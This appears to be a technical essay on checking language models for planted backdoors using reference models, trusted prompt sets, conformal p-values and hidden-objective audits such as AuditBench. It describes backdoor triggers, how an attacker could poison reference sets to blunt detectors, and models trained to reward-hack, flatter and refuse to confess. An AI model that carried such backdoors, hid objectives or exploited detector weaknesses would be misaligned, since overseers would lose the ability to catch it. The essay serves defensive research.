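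However, inability to scheme doesn't rule out a planted backdoor. The model doesn't need to plan or understand anything, because the attacker did the planning. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models with as few as 600 million parameters. Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoored models with 4 billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained "BadMagic", and another took a negative view of Elon Musk when he was the topic. Either model might fail every test of stealth and situational awareness, so the team would still need records of where its weak model came from.

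A weak reference also causes false alarms. Suppose the suspect model answers 900 of 1,000 difficult questions correctly and the reference answers 600. On at least 300 questions, the suspect is right and the reference is wrong, so the suspect's correct answers would look abnormal. A weak reference can also miss real faults. If the suspect hides a subtle security hole in a long program, a weak model may assign the faulty line as high a probability as the correct one. The team could restrict the comparison to questions the weak model answers well, but people can usually check those themselves.

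Reference models that lack situational awareness will probably fall further behind the models they have to judge because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models are starting to show it reliably in tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, now tracks stealth and situational awareness as a formal capability level. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, Google has to judge either that the safeguards are adequate or that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. A team whose reference model reached this level would likewise need a reason to trust it other than a lack of these capabilities.

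### The compiler attack and Wheeler's check

Computer security has an older version of the team's problem. A compiler is a program that turns source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Compilers are themselves programs, so people normally use one compiler to build the next. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* divides the attack into three steps:

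1. The attacker adds a backdoor to the source code of a login program. Anyone who reads the code can find it.
2. The attacker moves the backdoor into the compiler, which now inserts it whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source code is clean, but the compiler's is not.
3. The attacker makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler, and then restores the compiler's original source code.

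All the source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one is corrupted too. Reading the code doesn't reveal the corruption, and neither does rebuilding the compiler, because the only compiler available to rebuild it is the corrupted one.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect executable *A* is supposed to be what you get when the compiler with source code *S* compiles its own source. The defender also has a trusted compiler *T*. The check works as follows:

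1. Compile *S* with *A* and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. A corrupted compiler would pass this test too, but a failure shows that some setting or input is not under control.
2. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *B*, is a new version of the suspect compiler.
3. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* will look different from *A*, because *T* translates source code into machine instructions in its own way. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both are correct translations of *S*, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and *C* should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains a hidden attack that copies itself, *C* will lack the attack and differ from *A*.

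The check requires that *T* can compile *S*, and that a compiler built from *S* always gives the same output for the same input. *T* can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as nothing hidden in it affects how it compiles *S*. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* points out that defenders can choose *T* after the attack has taken place. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt compilers without knowing which one the defenders will choose.

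### Why the exact check fails for neural networks

For a language model, the training data and training program correspond to source code, and the weights correspond to the executable. The equivalent check would be to retrain the model with trusted tools and compare the weights. Even if the team had the data and money to do this, the weights of an uncompromised model would almost certainly not match the retrained ones.

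Part of the reason is that training involves random choices, but developers can fix those in advance. Rounding is harder to control. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that train a model add many values in parallel, often in an order that varies between runs. Each difference affects the next update to the weights, and over many thousands of updates the two models become increasingly different. Developers can force a fixed order on one set of machines, but Wheeler's check depends on using different tools, and different chips or software would usually round differently.

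A single differing bit is a warning sign with compilers, but two untampered training runs of a neural network may differ in nearly every weight, so the team can't learn anything from a mismatch.

A perfect match would not show that the model is uncompromised either. Wheeler's check shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, which programmers must still read for malicious instructions. Nobody can read trillions of words of training text that way. If the text contained 250 poisoned documents, retraining with an unaltered program would reproduce the backdoor, and the weights would match. The check could detect only changes to the training program or direct edits to the weights.

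### Comparing models token by token

A less exact comparison can still be useful. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, use a reference model to correct a suspect model while it writes. The suspect proposes four tokens at a time, and the reference calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them. Every token gets a suspicion score:

score = suspect's probability for the token / reference's probability for the token

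If the score is 20 or more, the method discards that token and any after it, the reference generates a replacement, and the suspect continues from there. Suppose the suspect gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the reference gives it 0.3, the score is 3 and the method keeps the token, but if the reference gives it 0.001, the score is 900 and the method replaces it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on five backdoored models:

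| What the backdoor does | Attack succeeds without CleanGen | Attack succeeds with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slants the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Adds a line to computer code | 45% | 0% |
| Favours a particular brand | 20% | 0% |
| Produces harmful answers, with a trigger spread over several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Produces harmful answers, with a trigger in one turn | 77% | 3% |

On harmless prompts, the method replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, and the quality of the answers hardly changed. Generating an answer took about 1.3 times as long on average. The reference could be a weaker model because it only had to assign low probability to the attacker's words rather than write the whole answer.

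CleanGen also worked when the reference model had a different backdoor. Li and colleagues tested six pairings of models with different backdoors, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. A backdoored reference assigns high probability to its own attacker's words, usually after its own trigger, so it still assigns low probability to the other attacker's words. The team may therefore be able to use a compromised reference if its backdoor differs from the suspect model's.

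These tests favoured the method in two ways. Li and colleagues left out pairs of models with the same backdoor, because the method assumes that the two models don't share one. The suspect and reference models were also all derived from Meta's Llama models, partly because the method needs both models to divide text into the same tokens. Their finetuning differed, but a backdoor planted in Llama's pretraining could have been in both.

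The formula also tends to miss a bad choice between two ordinary options, though it is good at catching words that would be surprising in context. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token can reach a score of 20 only if the reference gives it a probability of 5% or less. Suppose an attacker makes the suspect recommend an encryption library with a security hole, and an uninformed reference would name that library 40% of the time. The score can't exceed 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, so the recommendation stays.

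*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes using several models for a similar check on computer code. Each model writes a program for the same request, the others calculate the log probability of its tokens, and the user takes the program with the highest average. McDanel assumes that the models have diverse origins and that the malicious part is large compared with the rest of the program. A small malicious part may barely change the average. Suppose a program has 500 tokens, and the other models give each ordinary token a log probability of −0.5. If an attacker's line takes up 10 tokens with a log probability of −5 each, the average falls only from −0.5 to −0.59. An honest programmer with an unusual style could easily score worse. CleanGen avoids this dilution by judging each token separately.

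### Comparing models with different designs

The models least likely to share a fault are often the hardest to compare. Models from two developers may divide text into different tokens and have different numbers of activations. Even if the numbers match, the 500th activation in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other, so the team can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's.

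A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single list of features to describe both models. It is a separate small network that receives both models' activations on the same text and is trained to reconstruct each model's activations using only a few features at a time. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activations represents something that the other model doesn't represent in the same way. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the list for each model alone.

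They trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. By default, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the Qwen feature down led to a more truthful answer, and turning it up produced propaganda. In another pair, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text. They had not been looking for this feature, which suggests the method can reveal differences nobody thought to test for.

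Most features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. The results also varied between three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. All three found the Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the 100 million pairs would probably not produce a feature at all.

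The comparison doesn't show which model is at fault. If the team used Llama as the reference for Qwen, it might treat Llama's portrayal of America as normal for that reason alone. People have to examine each difference and decide which model, if either, behaves as it should.

### How independent two models really are

The case for an unrelated model rests on a simple calculation. Suppose that each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both models are faulty is

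0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that the developers both used some of the same data, and that this data has a 4% chance of putting the same fault in both models. For each model's total risk to remain 5%, its own separate sources of error must cause a fault about 1.04% of the time. The chance that both are faulty is then

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.0401, or 4.01%

This is 16 times the independent figure. The table shows what happens with other amounts of shared risk, always keeping each model's total at 5%:

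| Chance of a shared fault | Chance that both models are faulty | Chance that the reference is faulty if the suspect is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.34% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 51% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 80% |

Even these figures understate the importance of shared faults. If two models go wrong independently, they will usually go wrong in different ways, and CleanGen's results suggest that a comparison can still work. A fault from shared data is more likely to be the same in both, in which case the comparison would miss it. Adding more models would not help much with shared faults. A third independent model would cut the chance that all are faulty from 0.25% to about 0.01%, but if all three used the same data, the chance would stay at 4%.

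Nobody has measured how likely real language models are to share a fault, but it could happen in several ways. Most developers train on text from the public web. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, so the same pages could affect both a small reference model and a large suspect one. Developers may also buy finetuning data from the same contractors or use the same training software.

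Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, makes models related in a less obvious way, and a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from text that looks harmless. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by finetuning a Qwen model on answers from its own larger model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Communist Party feature in both this model and the original Qwen. They make no claim about where the features came from. The cause could be the common Qwen ancestor, or similar data and rules at the two Chinese companies. Either way, a team that used one of these models to check the other might see nothing unusual.

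Two models can also fail on the same inputs even if they share nothing. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. As Wheeler recounts, when one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Some parts of a task are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

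Wheeler defends his compiler check by arguing that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying attack by accident. The same argument applies to a language model with a planted trigger phrase, unless the attacker tampered with both models, but not to faults from ordinary training. If two developers reward answers that human raters like, both models may learn to flatter users, even if the developers share no data, staff or software.

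The team can look for shared faults by asking both models multiple-choice questions and comparing their answers where both are wrong. With four options, two models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Much higher agreement would suggest that they make the same kinds of mistake, although some wrong answers are plausible enough that any model might choose them. Low agreement would be mildly reassuring, but it couldn't rule out a shared backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of the questions.

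Choosing a reference model often means trading off independence from the suspect against ability. The Pythia models are strongly independent because they were trained on the Pile, which is old and open to inspection. But the largest has only 12 billion parameters and would raise false alarms on most of the difficult tasks the team cares about. A recent model from another large company would be a far better reference for those tasks, but it is more likely to have been trained on the same web pages and the outputs of the same teacher models as the suspect.

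## Checking a reference set and allowing for contamination

Careful records, sifting, the model's own baseline and a second model can all leave a few bad prompts among the team's 1,000. The team therefore needs to know how many bad prompts its detector can tolerate and how many its checks could have missed.

### How clean is clean enough

Zeng and colleagues measured the tolerance of five defences that need clean images. They ran each defence with a clean reference set, then put a few poisoned or mislabelled images into the set and ran it again:

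| What the defence does | Bad images in the set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad images | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | catches 99.95% | catches 3.11% | 50% |
| Recognises backdoored models (MNTD) | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.9992 | AUROC 0.6278 | 0.5 |
| Repairs a backdoored model (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 12.58% of the time | 81.82% | 97.4% |
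| Repairs a backdoored model (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 18.83% of the time | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| Trains a classifier despite wrong labels (MW-Net) | 20 of 100 | accuracy 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The detector of poisoned images did far worse than discarding images at random when the reference set contained one poisoned image. It probably learns from the reference set what clean images look like, so a single image with the trigger could cause it to accept other images with the trigger as clean.

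Both repair methods paste a trigger onto some of the reference images and finetune the model on them, so it forgets the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. If the reference set contains poisoned images, the model relearns the link from them. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images than the other method, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why a few poisoned images can outweigh the repair.

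Functional attribution, which checks whether the losses on two inputs move together when the weights change slightly, is much more tolerant. Keenan and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with a backdoor that responds to a faint pattern blended over the picture. They contaminated the trusted set in several ways and measured how well the method still recognised images with that pattern (figures are AUROC):

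| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all trusted images | Class-based version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Heavy random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Averaging limits the harm that any one bad image can do. Suppose that two clean images have a correlation of 0.6, a clean and a triggered image 0.1, and two images with the same trigger 0.9. With a clean reference set, a new clean image has an average correlation of 0.6 with the set, and a new triggered image 0.1. If 5% of the set has the same trigger as the new triggered image, the averages become 0.575 and 0.14, which are still easy to tell apart. Contaminants with a different trigger rely on another mechanism, so they don't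 raise the triggered image's average. If a detector instead judged each input only by its most similar reference example, one bad example with the same trigger could let a triggered input pass.

The class-based version averages the correlations within each category and keeps the highest average. Contamination probably affects it more because the contaminants can be concentrated in one category. The trusted set had 2,500 images in ten categories, so 5% contamination is 125 images. If all of them counted towards the attacked category, they would make up about a third of it.

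Unfortunately, if the team draws its prompts from the text that backdoored its model, any contaminants will probably have the same trigger.

### What an inspection can rule out

Suppose the team draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection, has people check every one, and finds nothing wrong. Let *p* be the bad share of the collection and *c* the chance that a checker recognises a bad prompt. Each prompt reveals a fault with probability *pc*, so

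probability of finding no fault = (1 − *pc*)¹⁰⁰⁰

The team can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value it can't reject is about 3 / (1,000 × *c*):

| Share of bad prompts that the checkers catch | Highest contamination rate the team can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% |
| 89% | 0.34% |
| 36% (three independent checkers who each catch 14%) | 0.82% |
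| 14% | 2.1% |

The professional labellers in Zeng and colleagues' study caught about 89% of altered images with wrong labels, but under 14% of altered images with correct labels. Using three checkers per prompt would help less than the table suggests, because people tend to overlook the same subtle faults. If the checkers can't recognise a kind of fault at all, finding no faults of that kind puts no upper limit on how many the reference set contains.

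These limits apply to the collection. If the checkers were perfect, the set of 1,000 prompts itself would be clean, because they would have found every fault. But checkers with a 14% catch rate would miss all of 19 bad prompts 5.7% of the time, so the team can't rule out that many. Eight bad images were enough to ruin I-BAU's repair, and the checkers would miss all of eight bad prompts 30% of the time.

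The team could lower the limit by inspecting more prompts. To reach 0.1%, checkers who catch every fault would have to inspect about 3,000 prompts without finding one, and checkers who catch 14% of faults would have to inspect about 21,400. Doubling either the number of prompts or the catch rate halves the limit.

### Conformal p-values

The team also has to decide how high an anomaly score must be to justify an alarm. A conformal p-value ranks the score of a new prompt among the *n* reference scores:

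*p*-value = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

With 999 reference scores, a prompt that outscores all but three of them has a p-value of 4/1,000, or 0.004. If the team raises an alarm at 0.01 or below, it flags a prompt when at most nine reference scores match or exceed the prompt's score. A new clean prompt is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten and causes a false alarm 1% of the time.

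This works for any anomaly score if the reference prompts and new clean prompts are exchangeable, which means that someone who saw only the scores could not tell which were which. A reference set from 2020 doesn't meet this condition if users ask about recent news. The team must also fit the score on separate data. With Mahalanobis distance, for example, it can't calculate the average and covariance from the same 999 prompts that it ranks new prompts against.

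Even then, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all clean prompts. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) simulated six groups of harmless events and ranked them all against one pooled reference set. The overall false-alarm rate was right, but the average p-value ranged from 0.66 in one group to 0.33 in another, when it should have been 0.5 in each. The team could have the same problem if long programs naturally score higher than short questions. A separate reference set for each kind of prompt would solve this, but each set would need at least 99 prompts to allow an alarm at 1%, so 1,000 prompts could cover at most ten kinds.

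Now suppose that some of the 999 reference prompts are contaminants. Suppose also that they score as high as the anomaly the team wants to catch, and higher than every clean prompt. If there are *k* of them, the anomaly is equally likely to take any of the top *k* + 1 places, and the team catches it only if it lands in the top ten:

| Contaminants among the 999 | Chance of catching the anomaly | Chance that a clean prompt causes a false alarm |
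|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 9 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10/11, or 91% | 0% |
| 20 | 10/21, or 48% | 0% |
| 50 | 10/51, or 20% | 0% |

Up to nine contaminants in the reference set don't stop the detector from catching an anomaly this extreme, but they do hide milder anomalies. An anomaly that scores below five clean reference prompts would raise an alarm if the set were clean, but not if nine contaminants also scored above it. The falling false-alarm rate could also mislead the team into thinking the detector had improved.

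### When the false-alarm guarantee survives contamination

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a more general result. Let α be the intended false-alarm rate, *n*₀ the number of clean reference examples and *n*₁ the number of contaminants. Let *F* be the average share of contaminants that score no higher than the alarm cutoff. Then

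false-alarm rate ≤ α − [*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − *F*)

The test is conservative, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than intended, whenever *F* is below 1 − α. At a 1% alarm level, this holds when more than 1% of the contaminants score above the cutoff. Suppose 20 of the 999 prompts are contaminants. The false-alarm rate is at most 0.5% if five of them score above the cutoff, and at most 1.02% if none do.

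Contaminants that enter a reference set by chance can barely raise the false-alarm rate, even if they all have low scores. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) proves that if contaminants of any kind make up a random share η of the data, a test designed for a false-alarm rate of α has a rate of at most α / (1 − η) on clean data. For a 1% test with 5% contamination, that limit is 1.05%.

Araz and Spannowsky explain why high-scoring contamination has the opposite effect. Replacing a clean reference score with a higher one never reduces the number of reference scores above a new prompt's score, so it never lowers the prompt's p-value. In their simulation, 5% contamination cut a 5% false-alarm rate to about 0.9%. They describe this as failing safe, which is true for physicists, who mainly want to avoid announcing a particle that isn't there. But the team is more concerned about missing an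 anomaly, and contamination makes that error more common.

Bashari and colleagues measured the loss on six image datasets, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 5% contamination, the actual rate fell to 0.4%. The same detector would have found nearly twice as many outliers with a clean reference set.

An attacker who can choose which prompts to replace is a greater threat to the guarantee. Suppose the attacker sees the scores of 999 clean prompts and replaces the 20 highest-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones. A new clean prompt then triggers an alarm if its score would have ranked in the top 30 of the original set, so the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%. The team might respond by making the alarm less sensitive, which could be what the attacker wanted.

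The guarantee can also fail if contaminants get into the data used to fit the score. Suppose an anomaly lies 3 units from the average in a direction where clean prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is six standard deviations away. If 5% of the fitting data lies in the same place as the anomaly, the standard deviation rises to about 0.82 and the average shifts by 0.15. The anomaly is then only about 3.5 standard deviations away.

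### Corrections that use an upper bound

If the team can put an upper bound *b* on the number of contaminants, it can adjust the p-value. Dubey, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *LLmFPCA-detect*, derived two such corrections for a method that looks for unusual histories in dated texts, such as one customer's reviews. *C* is the number of reference scores at least as high as the new one:

- If the contaminants entered without regard to the scores, *p*-value = (1 + *C*) / (*n* − *b* + 1).
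- If someone may have replaced entries after seeing the scores, *p*-value = (1 + *b* + *C*) / (*n* + 1).

With 999 prompts and a bound of 20, correcting for random entry makes the test only slightly stricter. At the 1% level, the team would raise an alarm when no more than eight reference scores, instead of nine, match or exceed the prompt's score. Correcting for deliberate replacement raises the smallest possible p-value to 21/1,000, so no prompt could cause an alarm at that level. With this correction, an alarm at 1% is possible only if the bound is nine or less.

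In simulations by Dubey and colleagues that replaced the highest clean scores, the uncorrected test and the correction for random entry both raised too many false alarms. The correction for deliberate replacement controlled them, but once 5% or more of the references had been replaced, few or none of the simulated reference groups were large enough for it to allow an alarm at the 5% level.

Both corrections prevent false alarms by making alarms rarer, so neither helps detect an anomaly hidden by high-scoring contaminants. To detect one, the team would have to make the alarm more sensitive. If it is confident that the set contains at most 20 contaminants, it could raise the alarm level from 1% to 3%. It would then flag a prompt when up to 29 reference scores are at least as high, so the 20 contaminants could no longer hide an anomaly that outscores every clean prompt in the set. If the set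 turned out to be clean, the team would get 300 false alarms per 10,000 clean prompts instead of 100.

The corrections can't provide the bound, which Dubey and colleagues say must be "justified externally". They add that a contamination rate for the whole dataset is not enough, because the bad entries may be concentrated in one comparison group. They didn't know how many entries were bad in the Amazon reviews they analyzed, so they treat any bound as an assumption to vary. The team could use its inspection result to set the bound, which would be 19 if its checkers catch 14% of bad prompts.

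The team could also try to estimate the number of contaminants from the scores. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes the Storey estimator, a classical method for this. Clean prompts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should exceed 0.5. If only 480 of 1,000 suspect prompts do, the estimate is 960 clean prompts and 40 contaminants. But chance alone typically moves that count by about 16, which changes the estimate by 32, so the method could reveal gross contamination but not eight bad prompts. It also counts any contaminant with an ordinary score as clean. The team would already need a smaller clean set to calculate the p-values.

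### Deleting the highest scores

Deleting the reference prompts with the highest anomaly scores makes normal behaviour look narrower than it is, because some clean prompts also score high. Suppose all 999 prompts are clean and the team deletes the 20 with the highest scores. With 979 left, it raises an alarm when at most eight of them score as high as the new prompt. A new clean prompt now causes an alarm if it ranks in the top 29 of 1,000 (the original 999 plus itself), so the false-alarm rate is 2.9% instead of 1%.

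Bashari and colleagues found the same problem when they deleted as many images as there were contaminants. The intended false-alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rate was 1.7% with 1% contamination and 3.6% with 5% contamination.

Deleting high-scoring prompts can't show that the remaining ones are clean either. The set will always pass a second check with the same detector, because no high-scoring prompts are left. Contaminated prompts that score low stay in the set, and the detector would probably miss similar anomalies in use.

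Bashari and colleagues instead have people check the highest-scoring examples and remove only the confirmed outliers. With 50 checks, this worked as well as a perfectly clean reference set when contamination was 1%. At 5% contamination, it detected 79% more outliers than the uncleaned set, while a perfectly clean set detected 96% more. Using the 50 checks to build a small, fully verified set didn't work, because the smallest p-value from 50 examples is 1/51, which is too large to trigger an alarm at the 1% level.

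The proof covers only small numbers of checks, which for the team would mean ten prompts at a 1% alarm level. Larger numbers worked in the experiments too. The proof also assumes that checkers can recognise an outlier, which is doubtful when the model's answer is right.

### Christiano's allowance for bad reasons

Christiano's rule for flagging new cases, as defined in his post for the Alignment Research Center, allows for contamination in the reference set. The overseers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the reference behaviour that has bad causes, such as a thief fooling the cameras in the diamond example. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour is "plausibly good", and the detector flags a new case if even one of these sets fails to explain it.

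Suppose the diamond appears safe in the reference set for three reasons:

| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.5% |
| The thief fools the cameras | 0.5% |

If ε is 1%, the first two reasons together explain 99.5% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set. This set doesn't explain a new case of fooled cameras, so the detector flags that case. It doesn't flag a case where the guard stops a thief, because any set without the guard explains at most 90.5%. This works only if ε is in the right range. If ε were 0.1%, no set could leave out the fooled cameras, and the detector would accept them as normal. If it were 10%, a set could leave out the guard, and the detector would flag honest successes.

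This works only if each set of reasons is a selection of general mechanisms, like a selection of terms from a sum. If a set could exclude arbitrary individual cases, some set would always explain almost everything but not the new case, and the detector would flag every input.

Christiano illustrates the drawback with an extreme example. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important mechanisms make the diamond look stable on camera. A new case depends on just one of them. A plausibly good set can leave that mechanism out, so the detector can't distinguish the new case from tampering. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable, because one could use a smaller ε or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons match the normal mixture more closely.

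The team would face this problem on a smaller scale. Even after a perfect inspection of 1,000 prompts, up to 0.3% of the collection they came from could still be contaminated. If the team used that figure as ε, the detector could leave out any mechanism behind three or fewer of the 1,000 answers. If the set covered 500 kinds of request with two prompts each, and the model handled each kind by a somewhat different mechanism, every new request might be flagged. If the checkers caught 14% of faults, ε would be 2.1%, and the detector could leave out any mechanism behind 21 or fewer answers. The team can therefore reduce false alarms by including many examples of each kind of request, but with a fixed number of prompts, the set would then cover fewer kinds.

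The proposal remains theoretical because it needs a way to find and divide up the reasons for a model's behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a newer plan to monitor a model's training, detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to estimate how the model behaves on a given distribution of inputs. The plan wouldn't work with only the finished weights.

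### Tests with a known answer

The team can also estimate its checkers' catch rate by hiding 20 bad prompts among those they review. If the checkers find all 20, the team can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of prompts like these. If they find 18, that lower bound is 72%. If they find all 20 and no other faults in 1,000 prompts, the team can be at least 90% confident that contamination is no more than about 0.35%. The team can test a detector the same way, and can add known bad prompts to a copy of the reference set to see how quickly detection gets worse.

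These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones. For example, a team that had tested Johnston and colleagues' detectors only on addition would have greatly overestimated their performance on sentiment.

Auditing exercises apply the same idea to a whole model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

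One model can't show how much the result depends on the fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right:

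| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations adjusted to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |

In these tests, tools that only varied the prompts did better than tools that read or changed activations, so the second kind may not be the team's best option even though it has its model's weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into the right guess.

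No tool was best in every case. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But it identified a hidden concern with animal welfare more often without the summaries (60 runs) than with them (37).

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which behaviour it was. Some models learned each of the 14 behaviours from documents that described it, and others from example conversations that demonstrated it. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs. On models trained on conversations, its advantage over ordinary conversation was much smaller, and it had almost none if the training against confession had also penalised the model's earlier confessions. A high score on models trained one way is therefore weak evidence that a tool will succeed on the same fault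 planted another way, and even weaker evidence that it will succeed on a fault nobody planted.

All 56 models had a fault to find, and the agent always had to make ten guesses, so the exercise can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. To measure that, researchers need a control, such as a model trained in the same way but without the fault.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used twins to check claims about methods that remove backdoors from image classifiers. Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a backdoored model loses during the repair and attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran the same repairs on backdoor-free twins trained with the same recipe and random seed. In one benchmark, seven of eight methods also made the twin less accurate, by 0.13 percentage points for ordinary finetuning and 5.70 for I-BAU. I-BAU reduced the twin's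 accuracy more than the backdoored model's, so removing a backdoor can hardly explain the loss.

The twins revealed a second problem. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, a setting kept the learning rate from falling during training, which left the models less accurate than they should have been. Some repairs then appeared to improve the backdoored models, but they improved the twins too. When Xu and colleagues corrected the setting for one of these attacks, the average change on the twins went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

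A twin can be contaminated too. The benchmark's software requires some poisoned images for training, so most twins were trained with ten. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. One twin trained with ten poisoned images failed because the attack succeeded 11% to 16% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for a model trained without the trigger. They could run this check only because they knew the trigger.

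The team can't train a comparison copy of its own model without the original training data. It could instead finetune two copies of a small open model on identical data, plant a trigger in only one, and run its whole procedure on both. If the detector flags 3% of ordinary prompts in both copies, a similar rate in the suspect model is not evidence of a backdoor.

A passed test should reassure the team more if the test was likely to catch the kind of fault their model may have. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and an auditor that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor would have found the fault 87% of the time, as with the easiest group of models in AuditBench, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If it would have found the fault 35.5% of the time, the chance falls only to 6.7%, and if it can't detect that kind of fault, the chance stays at 10%. Both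 success rates are for faults that researchers chose and knew how to build, and nobody has a comparable figure for faults that arise in ordinary training.

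## Extending a small trusted set to a larger one

Thorough checking is slow, especially for the long, difficult answers where the team most needs a reference. Suppose an expert can fully vouch for only 30 prompts and their answers, and the team has another 100,000 from a public platform. The 30 are too few for a reference set, but they could help the team decide which of the others to trust.

### When most of the data may be bad

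Most of the sifting methods described earlier need a clean majority. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved that something weaker is possible without one. In their set-up, a share α of the data is real, and an adversary who has seen the real data chooses the rest. They study two goals:

- In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth.
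- In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a few verified points, which it can use to settle on one answer.

If half of the data is real and the other half is a copy shifted by a large amount, nothing in the data shows which half is real, so the best an algorithm can do is return a list of both possibilities. In the earlier example of the two encryption libraries, a sifter chose the one that most answers recommended. If it had returned both recommendations, one trusted answer about encryption would have been enough to choose between them.

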